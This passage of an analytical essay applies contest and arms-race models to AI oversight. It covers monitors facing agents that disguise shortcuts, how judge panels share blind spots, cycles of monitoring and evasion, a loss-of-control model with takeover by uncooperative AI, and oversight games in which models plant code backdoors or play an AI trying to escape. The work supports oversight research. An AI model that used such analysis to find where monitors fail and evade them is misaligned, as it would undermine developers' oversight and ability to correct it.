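Detection lowers g_watched, so the share rises and more harm is done through the unwatched channel. This is the paper's deflection theorem. In the paper's example, k is 0.5, the unwatched channel has strength 0.4, and the watched channel starts at 1 and loses about 63% of its strength with each unit of detection. The paper's formulas give these results.

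| Detection spending | Effort on unwatched channel | Harm, watched | Harm, unwatched | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.93 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Nagaraj and Lee emphasise the fourth column, but total harm falls by more than half. Raising detection from 0 to 4 leaves the defender worse off only if a unit of harm on the unwatched channel is at least 3.7 times as serious as one on the watched channel. That is possible in their setting, where harm on the unwatched channel is irreversible.

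The theorem also depends on the attacker having exactly one unit of effort and no other use for it. Suppose instead that the attacker could choose how much effort to make, and that each unit reduced its payoff by a fixed amount, set so that it would still choose one unit without detection. It would then choose its effort on each channel separately. Detection would drive it off the watched channel without shifting any effort to the other, and total harm would fall to 0.15. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker chooses its effort in this way, but it has only one target. As discovery improves, its effort rises until discovery reaches a quarter of the level that would deter it, then falls to zero. The chance of a break-in falls throughout.

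A coding agent with a fixed number of steps is somewhere in between, because honest work competes for the same steps. If honest work were as strong as the watched channel was at first, full detection would raise the unwatched share of effort only from 7% to 14%, and nearly all the rest would go into honest work. Deflection, like disguise, should therefore be strongest in agents that can't do the task honestly.

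Nagaraj and Lee argue from deflection that a defender facing a sufficiently capable attacker should spend nothing on detection and everything on prevention. Prevention here means removing the opportunity, as the Qwen Team did when it cut off network access. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the threshold is an attacker capability of about 2.5. With deflection switched off, the same formula gives a threshold of 3.7, so the conclusion depends largely on how effective they assume prevention to be.

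### What has to hold for AI oversight

Both models describe outsiders who spend their own resources and choose their own targets. Bono's erosion can occur in AI oversight only if evasion makes the monitor less effective. Extra monitoring will lead to more evasion only if training uses the monitor's output or the overseen system reasons about the monitor.

Deflection requires an unwatched channel that earns the system training reward or advances its own goals. Unlike a bank defending itself against hackers, the developer can also limit the agent's steps, close a channel, change the rewards or retrain the agent, so oversight during training probably works better than either model predicts. The models fit better when the overseer is monitoring an outside contractor, whose budget and rewards it doesn't control.

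### Monitors that share blind spots

An overseer might hope to make up for a weak monitor by averaging several. Nagaraj and Lee show why this stops helping when the monitors have errors in common. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of N monitors has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a correlation of 0.4, five monitors reduce the variance to 52% of its original value and a hundred reduce it to 41%, but no number of monitors can reduce it below 40%. Nagaraj and Lee apply this to monitors built on one underlying model. They stress that the shared error only slows detection. A violation that leaves no trace in anything the monitors read is a separate problem, because no number of monitors would find it.

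Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, going from three judges to nine triples the cost but adds only about half a vote, and a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time.

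Other panels give similar figures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges of product data were worth about 2.6 independent votes, with an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at 3.5 votes and finds that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors. Variety can still help. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) cites results in which combining varied monitors built on one model helped more than combining identical ones, though it finds that each monitor's skill matters too.

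None of these judging panels faced an opponent. If one did, its shared errors would do more harm. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses what happens when a search picks whichever answer a group of evaluators scores highest. Making the evaluators' errors less correlated leaves the search less random error to exploit, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Those 51 items are a 5% failure rate on a fixed set of questions, but if training rewarded an agent for whatever the panel passed, cases like these could come to make up a much larger share of what the panel saw.

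## Whether repeated responses settle down or cycle

Even if a contest has an equilibrium, two sides that start elsewhere may never reach it, and people often don't. In the standard laboratory contest in *Behavioral Variation in Tullock Contests* (Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss, 2014), only 7% of choices matched the equilibrium, about as many as random choice would produce.

The simplest model of how two sides might get there is called best-response dynamics. Without looking ahead, each side switches to its best response to what the other is spending now, then does the same again after the other side has moved.

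### The response curve

At r = 1, with equal effectiveness, the overseer's best response is

x1 = √(V1·x2) − x2

as long as x2 is below V1, and zero otherwise. With a stake of 100, the best response rises to 25 against an opponent who spends 25, then falls to 16 against 64 and to zero against 100. A side therefore raises its spending against a weak rival and cuts it against a strong one.

A side's best-response spending peaks at a quarter of its own stake, even when the sides differ in effectiveness. Once both sides have responded, neither will spend more than this. Best responses alone therefore can't make spending grow without limit while the stakes are fixed, though they can keep it rising and falling forever.

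### Taking turns

If two equal sides take turns responding to each other's spending, they settle almost at once. If each side's stake is 100 and one starts by spending 1, the successive responses are 9, 21, 24.8 and 25.0, and the equilibrium is 25. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) proved that this happens from any starting point, and that near the equilibrium each move roughly doubles the number of correct digits. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extended the result to equal sides whose marginal costs rise with effort.

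If the two sides are unequal, their spending may never settle. The overseer's advantage, k, is a1V1 divided by a2V2. In the table, the two sides are equally effective, the agent's stake is 100, and the overseer's stake is 200 or 1,000. The agent's initial spending is 10, and the overseer moves first in each round.

| Round | Overseer (k = 2) | Agent (k = 2) | Overseer (k = 10) | Agent (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
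| 1 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 90.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 45.4 | 22.0 | 64.9 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 44.3 | 22.3 | 109.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 22.2 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| 6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 131.6 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 44.4 | 22.2 | 82.6 | 8.3 |

At k = 10, rounds 4 to 6 repeat forever. When disguise rises, the overseer spends so much in response that the agent gives up. The overseer then cuts its budget to almost nothing, disguise becomes worthwhile again, and both sides spend more until the agent gives up. This is Ghosh and Goldberg's example, rescaled to a stake of 100. The 0.001 is a minimum outlay they had to assume, because the ratio form gives no best response to an opponent who spends nothing.

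The cycle doesn't depend on that assumption. If the agent has a small head start (b2 = 1), so that some undisguised shortcuts pass, the overseer alternates between 31 and 132, and the agent between 24 and zero. The overseer's average budget is about 82, almost the same as in equilibrium, but the overseer wins only 84% of the time instead of 91%, because it often spends a lot when the agent spends nothing and little when the agent spends 24. The cycle disappears only if the head start is above about 8.3, when the agent has no reason to disguise anything.

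### Where cycling begins

How the process behaves near the equilibrium depends on the slopes of the two response curves there. If the agent's effective effort is slightly above its equilibrium value, the overseer's response is too high by (k − 1)/2 times as much. The agent's next response then differs from equilibrium by −(k − 1)/(2k) times the overseer's error. After a full round, the original error has been multiplied by

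−(k − 1)²/(4k)

Because the factor is negative, each round overshoots and the error changes sign. The error shrinks to an eighth of its size each round at k = 2, where the factor is −0.125, and roughly doubles at k = 10, where the factor is about −2. The process settles only if the factor is between −1 and 1, which requires k to be below 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. By symmetry, the same limit applies when the agent is the favourite. It also applies if both sides move at once, each responding to the other's last budget, because this is equivalent to two separate turn-taking sequences running side by side.

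Ghosh and Goldberg put the boundary higher. They construct a cycle at k = 6.25 and report that their simulations converged whenever k was lower. But cycles also occur between 5.8 and 6.25. At k = 6, for instance, with stakes of 600 and 100, the agent ends up alternating between about 1 and 25 while the overseer alternates between about 26 and 97. The range is narrow, so a coarse set of simulations could easily miss it.

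Earlier work on competing firms explains both numbers. *Global bifurcations in a piecewise-smooth Cournot duopoly game* (Tramontana, Gardini and Puu, 2010) studies two firms that share a fixed total revenue in proportion to their output, which gives exactly the same response curves. The equilibrium loses stability when the advantage reaches 5.8. As the advantage grows further, a repeating pattern appears, its length doubles repeatedly, and the process becomes chaotic, so a tiny difference in starting budgets eventually leads to a completely different sequence.

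The chaos ends when the ratio of stakes reaches 6.25, because the favourite can then push the underdog out. An agent with a stake of 100 never spends more than 25, and an overseer with a stake of 625 responds to 25 by spending 100, just enough to make the agent quit. Above that ratio, nearly every starting point leads to a cycle like the one in the table. The cycle's length depends on k and on the minimum outlay.

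A side with an advantage of 5.8 wins 85% of the time in equilibrium. This is a problem for oversight because a developer would usually want to catch more than 85% of shortcuts, and at r = 1 every equilibrium with a catch rate that high is unstable under full best responses.

The limit depends on the decisiveness, r. Repeating the calculation for other values of r shows that the equilibrium is stable if r times the difference between the two sides' chances of winning is below about 0.71. That difference can't exceed 1, so if r itself is below 0.71, as with the exponent of 0.55 from Connect Four and Pentago, responses settle however unequal the sides are, at least if they start near equilibrium. With the exponent of 1.28 from Hex, the limit is an advantage of 2.6, just below the 2.7 at which the pure equilibrium disappears anyway.

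### Smaller steps

In the table, the overseer responds to a level of disguise that the agent is about to abandon. If both sides adjust gradually, the agent starts to cut back while the overseer's budget is still rising, and the budget never reaches the level that would drive the agent out.

Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, prove that spending in these contests always converges to the equilibrium if each side continuously moves towards its current best response at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. The proof is based on the sum of what each side could gain by switching to its best response immediately. Once at least two contestants are spending, this sum shrinks by at least 63% per unit of time, so it approaches zero, and it is zero only at the equilibrium.

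The theorem covers unequal sides, with different stakes and costs, and allows any number of contestants and any r up to 1. It assumes that everyone adjusts at the same relative speed. Elkind and colleagues expect convergence if the speeds differ but stay constant, though they have not proved it. If the speeds can change over time, the process may cycle, because the sides could again take turns, with one standing still while the other moves.

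Real adjustment happens in steps, and the permitted step shrinks as the contest becomes more lopsided. Sonis and Dridi (2003), in *Movement of Equilibrium of Cournot Duopoly and the Visualization of Bifurcations*, give the condition for the duopoly when both firms adjust at once. If the overseer closes a share λ of the gap to its best response in each round and the agent closes a share μ, the equilibrium is stable when

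(k + 1)²/(4k) < 1/λ + 1/μ

If both shares are the same, they must be below 8p1p2, where p1 and p2 are the equilibrium chances of winning.

| Overseer's advantage (k) | Overseer wins in equilibrium | Limit on the share of the gap closed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 85% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 66% |
| 19 | 95% | 38% |
| 99 | 99% | 8% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.8% |

Elkind and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. With a 16-fold advantage, two sides that each closed 50% of the gap at each step, above the limit of 44%, fell into a cycle that repeated every six steps. Bono's simulations used 15% steps and converged. In the standard contest, steps of that size would converge for any advantage up to about 51-fold.

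An overseer can prevent cycling by changing its own budget slowly, even if it can't control how fast the agent adapts. If the agent always jumps straight to its best response but the overseer moves only 10% of the way to its own each round, the equilibrium is stable up to an advantage of about 42.

Memory has a similar effect. Elkind and colleagues show that the process converges if each side responds to the average of everything the other has done so far and always spends at least some minimum amount. As the average covers more rounds, each new observation changes it less, so the steps shrink on their own.

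### Cycles and chaos in practice

Wärneryd argues in *Chaotic Dynamics in Contests* (2018) that short-sighted best responses can make spending in repeated contests chaotic, which may help explain why people in experiments often fail to settle at the equilibrium. Cavalli, Gilli and Naimzada note in *Endogenous interdependent preferences in a dynamical contest model* (2023) that experimenters see persistent, erratic swings in effort, which most earlier work attributed to random noise.

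The explanation fits some experiments better than others. With two equal sides and r = 1, best responses converge quickly, so they can't account for swings in experiments with evenly matched pairs. Elkind and colleagues' results imply that groups of five or more equal contestants can cycle if everyone switches at the same time. Cavalli and colleagues get oscillation in equal pairs by adding goodwill or spite towards the opponent that changes with experience. A larger prize makes the equilibrium less stable in their model, but in the standard contest, multiplying both stakes by the same factor doesn't affect its stability.

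Automated bidding offers some evidence of how instability affects average outcomes. In an example from *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), bidding programs converged, cycled or became chaotic depending on their learning rate, which sets how far each update moves. Average revenue and welfare stayed close to their equilibrium values when the programs cycled, but fell far below them when the programs became chaotic. In the contest with a head start, by contrast, the overseer loses seven percentage points even in an ordinary cycle.

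### Retraining as a jump

None of these contest models describes AI training, so applying them to it is a matter of interpretation. Large, infrequent retraining looks like taking turns. A developer might train a new monitor until it stops improving against the current agent, then train the next agent until it stops improving against that monitor. Frequent small updates to both systems look more like continuous adjustment. On this reading, two developers with the same AI models and total training budget could get different results. One could see a steady catch rate, while the other sees periods of heavy disguise alternate with periods of apparent good behaviour.

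The comparison is imperfect because training often stops well short of a best response. A retraining run is then a partial step, and partial steps are more stable. Reinforcement learning also follows the gradient, moving in whatever direction improves the reward, rather than aiming at a best response. Small gradient steps also converge near the equilibrium at r = 1. But *Agentic Markets* (2025), which examines gradient learners in a two-sided contest at r = 2, notes that guaranteeing convergence from every starting point would require a further stability condition.

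The cycle also needs an overseer that cuts its budget when disguise disappears. A monitor like the Qwen Team's, whose list of patterns grows over time, wouldn't complete the cycle unless somebody also removed patterns or reduced the computing. More generally, a minimum budget stops the cycle. For example, if k = 10 and the overseer never spends less than its equilibrium budget of 82.6, the agent stops using disguise after an overshoot, but the overseer then cuts its budget only to 82.6. The agent returns to 8.3, and neither has a reason to change again.

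To test this interpretation, researchers could train a monitor and an agent against each other on two schedules with equal total computing, one with a few long phases in which the opponent is frozen and one with many short phases. The computing the monitor uses would be deducted from its reward, to give it a reason to cut back. If the contest model is right and r is near 1, spending should rise and fall repeatedly on the long schedule when the monitor's advantage is above about 5.8, and settle on the short one. Disguise should also collapse just after monitoring peaks.

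The catch rate could also swing because a monitor trained only on recent attempts may lose the ability to detect older tricks, which then work again. Repeating the experiment with both budgets held fixed would distinguish between the two explanations. If the catch rate still rose and fell, the cause would be the choice of tricks rather than the amount of spending.

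## When spending keeps growing

When r = 1 and the stakes are fixed, spending can cycle as each side responds to the other, but a side's best response is never more than a quarter of its own stake. That ceiling can disappear if the loser has to pay the winner's costs, if the sides follow fixed rules without weighing costs against gains, if one side keeps improving and the other insists on keeping up, or if each side can always add a little to what it has already spent.

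### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. If x1 and x2 are the two sides' spending, they are

rate of change of x1 = c1x2 − f1x1 + h1

rate of change of x2 = c2x1 − f2x2 + h2

Here c1 measures how strongly side 1 reacts to side 2's spending. Richardson called f1 "fatigue", which is how much side 1's own costs hold back its spending, and h1 "grievance", which makes side 1 arm even if neither side has any weapons. The equations don't include a stake or a chance of winning. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

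Suppose side 2 permanently raises its spending by 1. Side 1's spending then rises by c1/f1, the point where fatigue offsets the reaction. Side 2 reacts to that rise by adding c1c2/(f1f2). If this product is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and spending settles, so the condition for stability is

f1f2 > c1c2

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the same condition from the equation z² + (f1 + f2)z + f1f2 − c1c2 = 0. Its two solutions are the rates at which a deviation from equilibrium grows, and both are negative only if f1f2 is larger than c1c2.

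For example, if f is 1, h is 10 and c is 0.5 for both sides, each side's spending settles at 20. If c is 1.5 instead and both sides start at zero, each side's spending reaches 13 after one year, 224 after five and about 2,900 after ten. If the stake were 100, each side's spending would exceed it during the fourth year.

Spending can't keep growing between two sides that choose best responses in the standard contest, because the underdog cuts back when the favourite spends more. Richardson's equations assume instead that each side spends more when the other does.

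A developer could adopt a rule of this kind without intending an arms race. Smith's example is Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. If a developer told its monitoring team to maintain twice the agent's effort, c1/f1 would be 2, and spending would settle only if the agent aimed for less than half the monitor's effort. A fixed monitoring budget would make c1 zero and keep spending from growing without limit, however the agent reacted. Spending also settles if each side reacts only to the gap between the other's spending and its own, because neither side is then trying to get ahead.

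Richardson tested his model on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. For each extra £100 million in the total, annual growth was about £73 million higher, which implies an unstable race. A straight line fit the data very closely, but there were only four points.

Later evidence is weaker. Smith points out that pressures within each country could produce the same growth without either reacting to the other, and concludes that there is limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan's spending seemed to fit such equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then broke down at about the time both went nuclear.

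### A rival that keeps improving

In their model of attacks on the financial system, Nagaraj and Lee also consider a defender whose detection must keep pace with an attacker's capability, which grows at a constant rate g. If each unit of detection costs the same every year, the bill grows at rate g too. Let C be the initial annual cost and d the discount rate, which measures how much less a cost counts for each year it is delayed. The total discounted cost is then

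C / (d − g)

This is finite only if g is below d. A defender whose whole discounted budget is B can keep up only if

g ≤ d − C/B

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, C is 0.5, d is 10% and B is 8, so the limit on growth is 3.75% a year. Their formula gives these costs.

| Attacker's growth rate | Spending in year 20 | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3.75% | 1.1 | 8 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 10 |
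| 9% | 3.0 | 50 |
| 10% | 3.7 | No limit |

A finite budget can be enough even when spending grows faster than the 3.75% limit. At 5% growth, for example, a budget of 10 is enough, so Nagaraj and Lee's claim that no finite budget is enough above the limit is too strong. Every finite budget fails only when growth reaches the discount rate. Even then, no single year is impossibly expensive. The total is unlimited because the race never ends and the present value of each year's spending doesn't shrink.

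The result also depends on the defender refusing to fall behind. An overseer that had a fixed stake and weighed costs against gains would let more violations through rather than let its spending grow without limit.

### Containment and runaway

Nagaraj and Lee's second model adds prevention, P, which stands for how much of the dangerous opportunity the defender has removed. The attacker's capability, A, and prevention change as follows:

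rate of change of A = A × (0.5e^(−P) − 0.1)

rate of change of P = 0.3 − 0.5A

In the worked example, the attacker's capability (A) grows when prevention (P) is below 1.61 and shrinks when P is above it, because an attacker with fewer targets has less to gain from improving. The defender adds 0.3 units of prevention a year, but a capable attacker opens up new opportunities for attack, so prevention builds up only while A is below 0.6.

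The attacker's capability (A) and the defender's prevention (P) balance at A = 0.6 and P = 1.61. This is a saddle point, so most small disturbances push the system further away. A dividing line through the point separates starting positions that lead to containment, where the threat dies away, from those that lead to runaway, where prevention erodes to nothing and capability grows without limit. For containment, the defender needs an initial P of at least about 0.7 if A starts at 0.3, and about 3.4 if A starts at 1.2. If A starts below about 0.12, the attacker is contained even if the defender starts with no prevention.

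Neither side makes choices in this model, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. The defender adds 0.3 a year whether it is winning or losing, so harm grows out of control while spending on prevention stays constant. A real defender would probably spend more as it lost ground, and might then cross back over the line. The model shows why acting early can be cheaper, but it doesn't predict how much either side would spend.

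In a separate calculation, the attacker chooses how much to invest. If prevention halves the harm from each unit of capability, the attacker's optimal investment also halves, so total harm falls to a quarter.

### Removing a permission instead of watching it

Nagaraj and Lee contrast repeated detection with permanently removing a dangerous option, for example by revoking a credential or deleting a destructive tool. In their example, removal has a one-time cost of 2, however fast the attacker improves. Detection costs 5 if the attacker does not improve and 50 if it improves by 9% a year.

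In Nagaraj and Lee's model, spending on detection limits harm that the defender can undo, while spending on removal prevents harm that it can't. A developer that revoked a coding agent's permission to delete a production database would still need to check the agent's code for copied fixes.

The one-off price of removing a permission also leaves out the permission's value. If the permission let an agent do useful work worth 0.1 a year, and that value grew by 9% a year, giving it up would cost 10 in discounted terms. Removal would still cost less than detection in this example, but its cost would now depend on growth. Removal is most attractive for permissions that an agent rarely needs.

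Partial hardening is an intermediate case. If each added layer of protection cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, a defender can offset exponential growth in the attacker's capability by adding layers at a constant rate. The discounted cost then stays finite as g approaches d, provided that a more capable attacker doesn't find new openings. If the attacker does find them, the cost of hardening also grows without limit. A coding agent that learns new uses for its permitted tools is probably closer to an attacker that finds new openings.

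### Small steps and sunk costs

Spending can escalate even when nobody's capability changes. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) introduced an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Suppose one person has bid 95 cents and another $1. The first loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05. The second person then faces the same choice. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) recounts Shubik's advice to play it with a large crowd at a party, before people start to calculate. In experiments, the dollar sells for considerably more than a dollar.

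Each bidder is right to ignore money that is already lost. The mistake is to treat each raise as if it would end the auction. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, found that if two bidders look ahead, bid in steps of 5 cents and know that they each have $2.50, the first should bid 60 cents and the other should stay silent.

The reasoning works backwards from the budget. Nobody should pay an extra dollar to win a dollar, so 95 cents is the largest raise worth making. If the other bidder responds, a bidder at $1.55 can therefore raise to $2.50, the full budget, which nobody can beat. Similarly, a bidder at 60 cents can raise to $1.55. The other bidder, who has bid nothing, would have to spend more than a dollar to reach either $1.55 or $2.50, so they give up.

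This solution is fragile. Under the formula in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, by Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, the right opening bid is 95 cents if both budgets are $2.85, but 5 cents if they are $2.90. They note later work in which escalation returns when bidders randomise or are unsure of each other's strength. They also show that if both bidders care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit, one spends its whole budget and the other stops a dollar short of its own. With budgets of $2.50 each, they pay a total of $4 for a dollar.

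In the related war of attrition, both sides pay a fixed amount each round until one gives up. Suppose the prize is 100 and each round costs each side 1. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each quits with a probability of about 1% per round. Staying another round therefore gives a side about a 1% chance of winning 100, so its expected gain equals the cost of the round. Neither side becomes more likely to quit as its spending grows, because past spending doesn't affect what it can still gain. On average, their combined spending equals the prize, but it exceeds the prize 37% of the time and twice the prize 14% of the time.

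Oddly, in the same equilibrium, the side with more at stake is more likely to lose. If the overseer's stake is 1,000 and the agent's is 100, the overseer has to quit ten times as readily as the agent to keep the agent indifferent between quitting and continuing, so the overseer wins only 9% of the time. The game also has equilibria in which one side is sure to persist and the other quits at once. These seem more plausible when the overseer has much more to lose and can show that it won't give up.

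A monitor that can always ask another question and an agent that can always add to its cover story are in a similar position. The developer can end the escalation by limiting the number of questions, but an agent that knows the limit may only have to maintain its story until the limit is reached. A better rule would be to reject the work if doubts remain at that point.

### Many battles for one prize

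Oversight may also be a series of separate battles, such as successive attempts to close and reopen the same loophole. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two equal players who fight one battle after another for a single prize. It proves that, on average, the players together spend less than the prize is worth in any contest that could end after a finite number of battles, even if it could also go on forever.

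How close spending comes to the value of the prize depends on whether early victories last. The table applies their model to short contests, with r = 1 in each battle.

| Rule for winning the prize | Share consumed | Slightly longer version | Share consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 64% | Best of five | 64% |
| Lead by two | 63% | Lead by three | 63% |
| Win two in a row | 68% | Win three in a row | 78% |

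A single battle would consume 50%. Making a best-of or lead-by contest longer barely raises that share, because both players try less hard once one has an early lead. The player who is behind has little hope, and the leader needs little effort to stay ahead. Deng and colleagues prove that the share consumed stays below 100% by a fixed margin no matter how long these contests get.

When a player has to win several battles in a row, one defeat wipes out the leader's progress. The player who is behind therefore always has a reason to fight, and the share of the prize that the players spend approaches 100% as the required streak grows. Deng and colleagues find the same result in a contest where the lead keeps changing hands in an unstable environment. They relate it to the Red Queen effect in evolution, where species have to keep adapting just to hold their position. Spending consumes nearly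 the whole prize only if the leader still has a reason to push for victory and its lead can always be reversed.

By this logic, a contest should involve less spending when lessons from monitoring one agent carry over to the next than when each new model makes the monitor obsolete. But even in the most wasteful of these contests, total spending averages no more than the value of one prize. Spending can keep growing only if new prizes keep appearing, as they would if every new model brought new loopholes.

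### When AI helps to build the oversight

In the standard contest, each round starts afresh. But if AI systems help to develop their own monitors, the result of one round affects who does the work in the next. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a model of this feedback. The model divides the AI labour that produces future AI systems into cooperative work, which helps improve oversight, and uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee.

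The share of uncooperative behaviour that oversight covers is m/(m + e), where m is the accumulated stock of monitoring and e is the stock of evasion and other obstacles. This is the ratio form with r = 1, although EleutherAI doesn't derive it from contest theory. People and cooperative AI labour add to m, while uncooperative AI labour adds to e. Larger and faster AI systems also add to e, because they are harder to observe even if nobody is hiding anything.

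Developers must also fix what they find. Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. In its central estimates, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative at the start, oversight covers half of that, and leakage is about 6%. The uncooperative share then rises to about 25% and stays there.

About three times as much monitoring, relative to AI development as a whole, would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. Fixing known problems about six times as fast would also keep it below 10%, but even extremely fast fixes couldn't get it below about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have seen. In the model, monitoring's share of development has to increase only once, though the amount of monitoring must still grow with AI labour. If leakage were 90%, as EleutherAI assumes when it models the scenario *AI 2027*, both monitoring and fixing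 would have to become 30 times as productive to keep the uncooperative share down to slightly above 10%.

The starting point matters much less here than in Nagaraj and Lee's saddle. Changing only the initial uncooperative share does not change the long-run result, but changing how well uncooperative work reproduces itself can lead to a very different one. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, the modeller's companion post, reports that raising this reproduction rate by only 3–4% leads to a complete takeover by uncooperative AI.

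There is little evidence for that rate. EleutherAI sets it equal to the rate for cooperative work, largely for lack of a better estimate. It also treats all current misbehaviour as self-propagating, although it says most isn't. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The companion post puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions. The model assumes that fixes never affect cooperative work by mistake, so EleutherAI says the model isn't well suited to estimating what control costs.

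One of its predictions does fit existing data. Newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same older AI models, according to scores in Anthropic's published reports. But almost any theory in which audits improve would predict this, so it is weak evidence for the feedback itself.

### Whether cheaper computing keeps the bill down

Even if monitoring effort keeps growing, spending may not, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Nagaraj and Lee hold the price of detection constant. If the price instead falls at a rate s, their formula for total cost becomes

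C / (d + s − g)

In the example with 9% growth, a price that falls by 5% a year cuts the total from 50 to about 8. If the price falls as fast as the attacker improves, the total is 5, the same as for an attacker that doesn't improve. So the objection is correct when prices fall quickly enough. The total stays finite as long as the attacker's growth rate is below the sum of the discount rate and the rate of price decline.

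But cheaper computing also helps the other side. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, find that it lets more developers reach a given level of performance and raises the performance available. In oversight, s and g may therefore rise together. If the capability a monitor had to match grew tenfold each year and the price of monitoring each unit of capability halved, the annual bill would still grow fivefold each year. EleutherAI estimates that computing capacity multiplied by algorithmic efficiency grows 10–15 times a year, but part of that growth comes from buying more chips, and nobody knows how much extra monitoring the growth requires.

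Total spending also depends on the number of tasks. If the cost of checking one task halves while agents do three times as many tasks, total spending rises by half.

When each side in a contest weighs its spending against a fixed stake, cheaper computing that helps both sides equally doesn't reduce what they spend, because they produce more checking and disguise for the same money.

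## What has been measured in oversight games between language models

The contest models take each side's effectiveness as given. Researchers can measure something close to it by having language models play games in which one side tries to catch the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of this kind, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which measured how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the capability of both sides. They call the overseer the Guard and the overseen system the Houdini, and played up to 14 models against each other in both roles.

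### Four games

In the party game Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia member and the other five are villagers, who act as the overseer. The Mafia member eliminates someone each night, and the survivors talk and vote someone out each day.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. A judge that can't see the source text picks the winner. The judge is the overseer of the two debaters.

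In Backdoor Code, the overseen system adds a hidden fault to a working program. It wins if the program still passes its original tests, the fault produces a wrong answer on an input the system has chosen, and the overseer doesn't flag the code.

Wargames is a role-play about an AI at a fictional company. One model plays the AI and tries to escape, another plays the monitor that tries to stop it, and a third narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

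### Two ratings for each model

A model that is good at catching others may be poor at avoiding detection, so Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. They chose the ratings that made the observed results most likely under the Elo formula, in which a 400-point lead gives a 91% chance of winning.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They proposed a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't really play the game, and its rating is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line, whose slope is the number of rating points gained per point of general ability. Above a second, higher level, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so the rating is flat again.

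The full curve appeared in a simple counting game, where players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and ratings stopped rising once the programs found the winning strategy. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues included a flat part only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

General ability helped the overseer more in three of the four games. In Mafia, both sides' ratings rose, but the villagers' rose faster. In Debate, on questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat. This makes sense if a better debater is better at both defending and attacking the false answer. On one of the other three sets of questions, neither side's rating changed much. In Wargames, the monitor's rating rose and the escaping AI's barely changed.

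Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern. The overseen system's rating rose steeply, while the overseer's was nearly flat. Stronger models did better because they were better at producing faults that worked, and a working fault was no more likely to escape detection if a stronger model had written it. In Bono's terms, this is amplification rather than erosion, because the extra ability would help even without a monitor. The overseer also had a large initial advantage, and even the strongest overseen systems won only about half their games against the weakest overseers.

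### Chains of oversight

A developer may have no trusted model strong enough to check its newest one. In a chain of oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that a chain of n checks works is

p(chain) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

where each factor is the overseer's chance of winning that step. Adding steps makes each check easier, but it also creates more chances to fail.

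Suppose both slopes are 1, the newest model is 400 points above the trusted one in general ability, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point lead over an equally capable opponent. If the trusted model checks the newest one directly, the ability gap cancels this lead, and the check succeeds 50% of the time.

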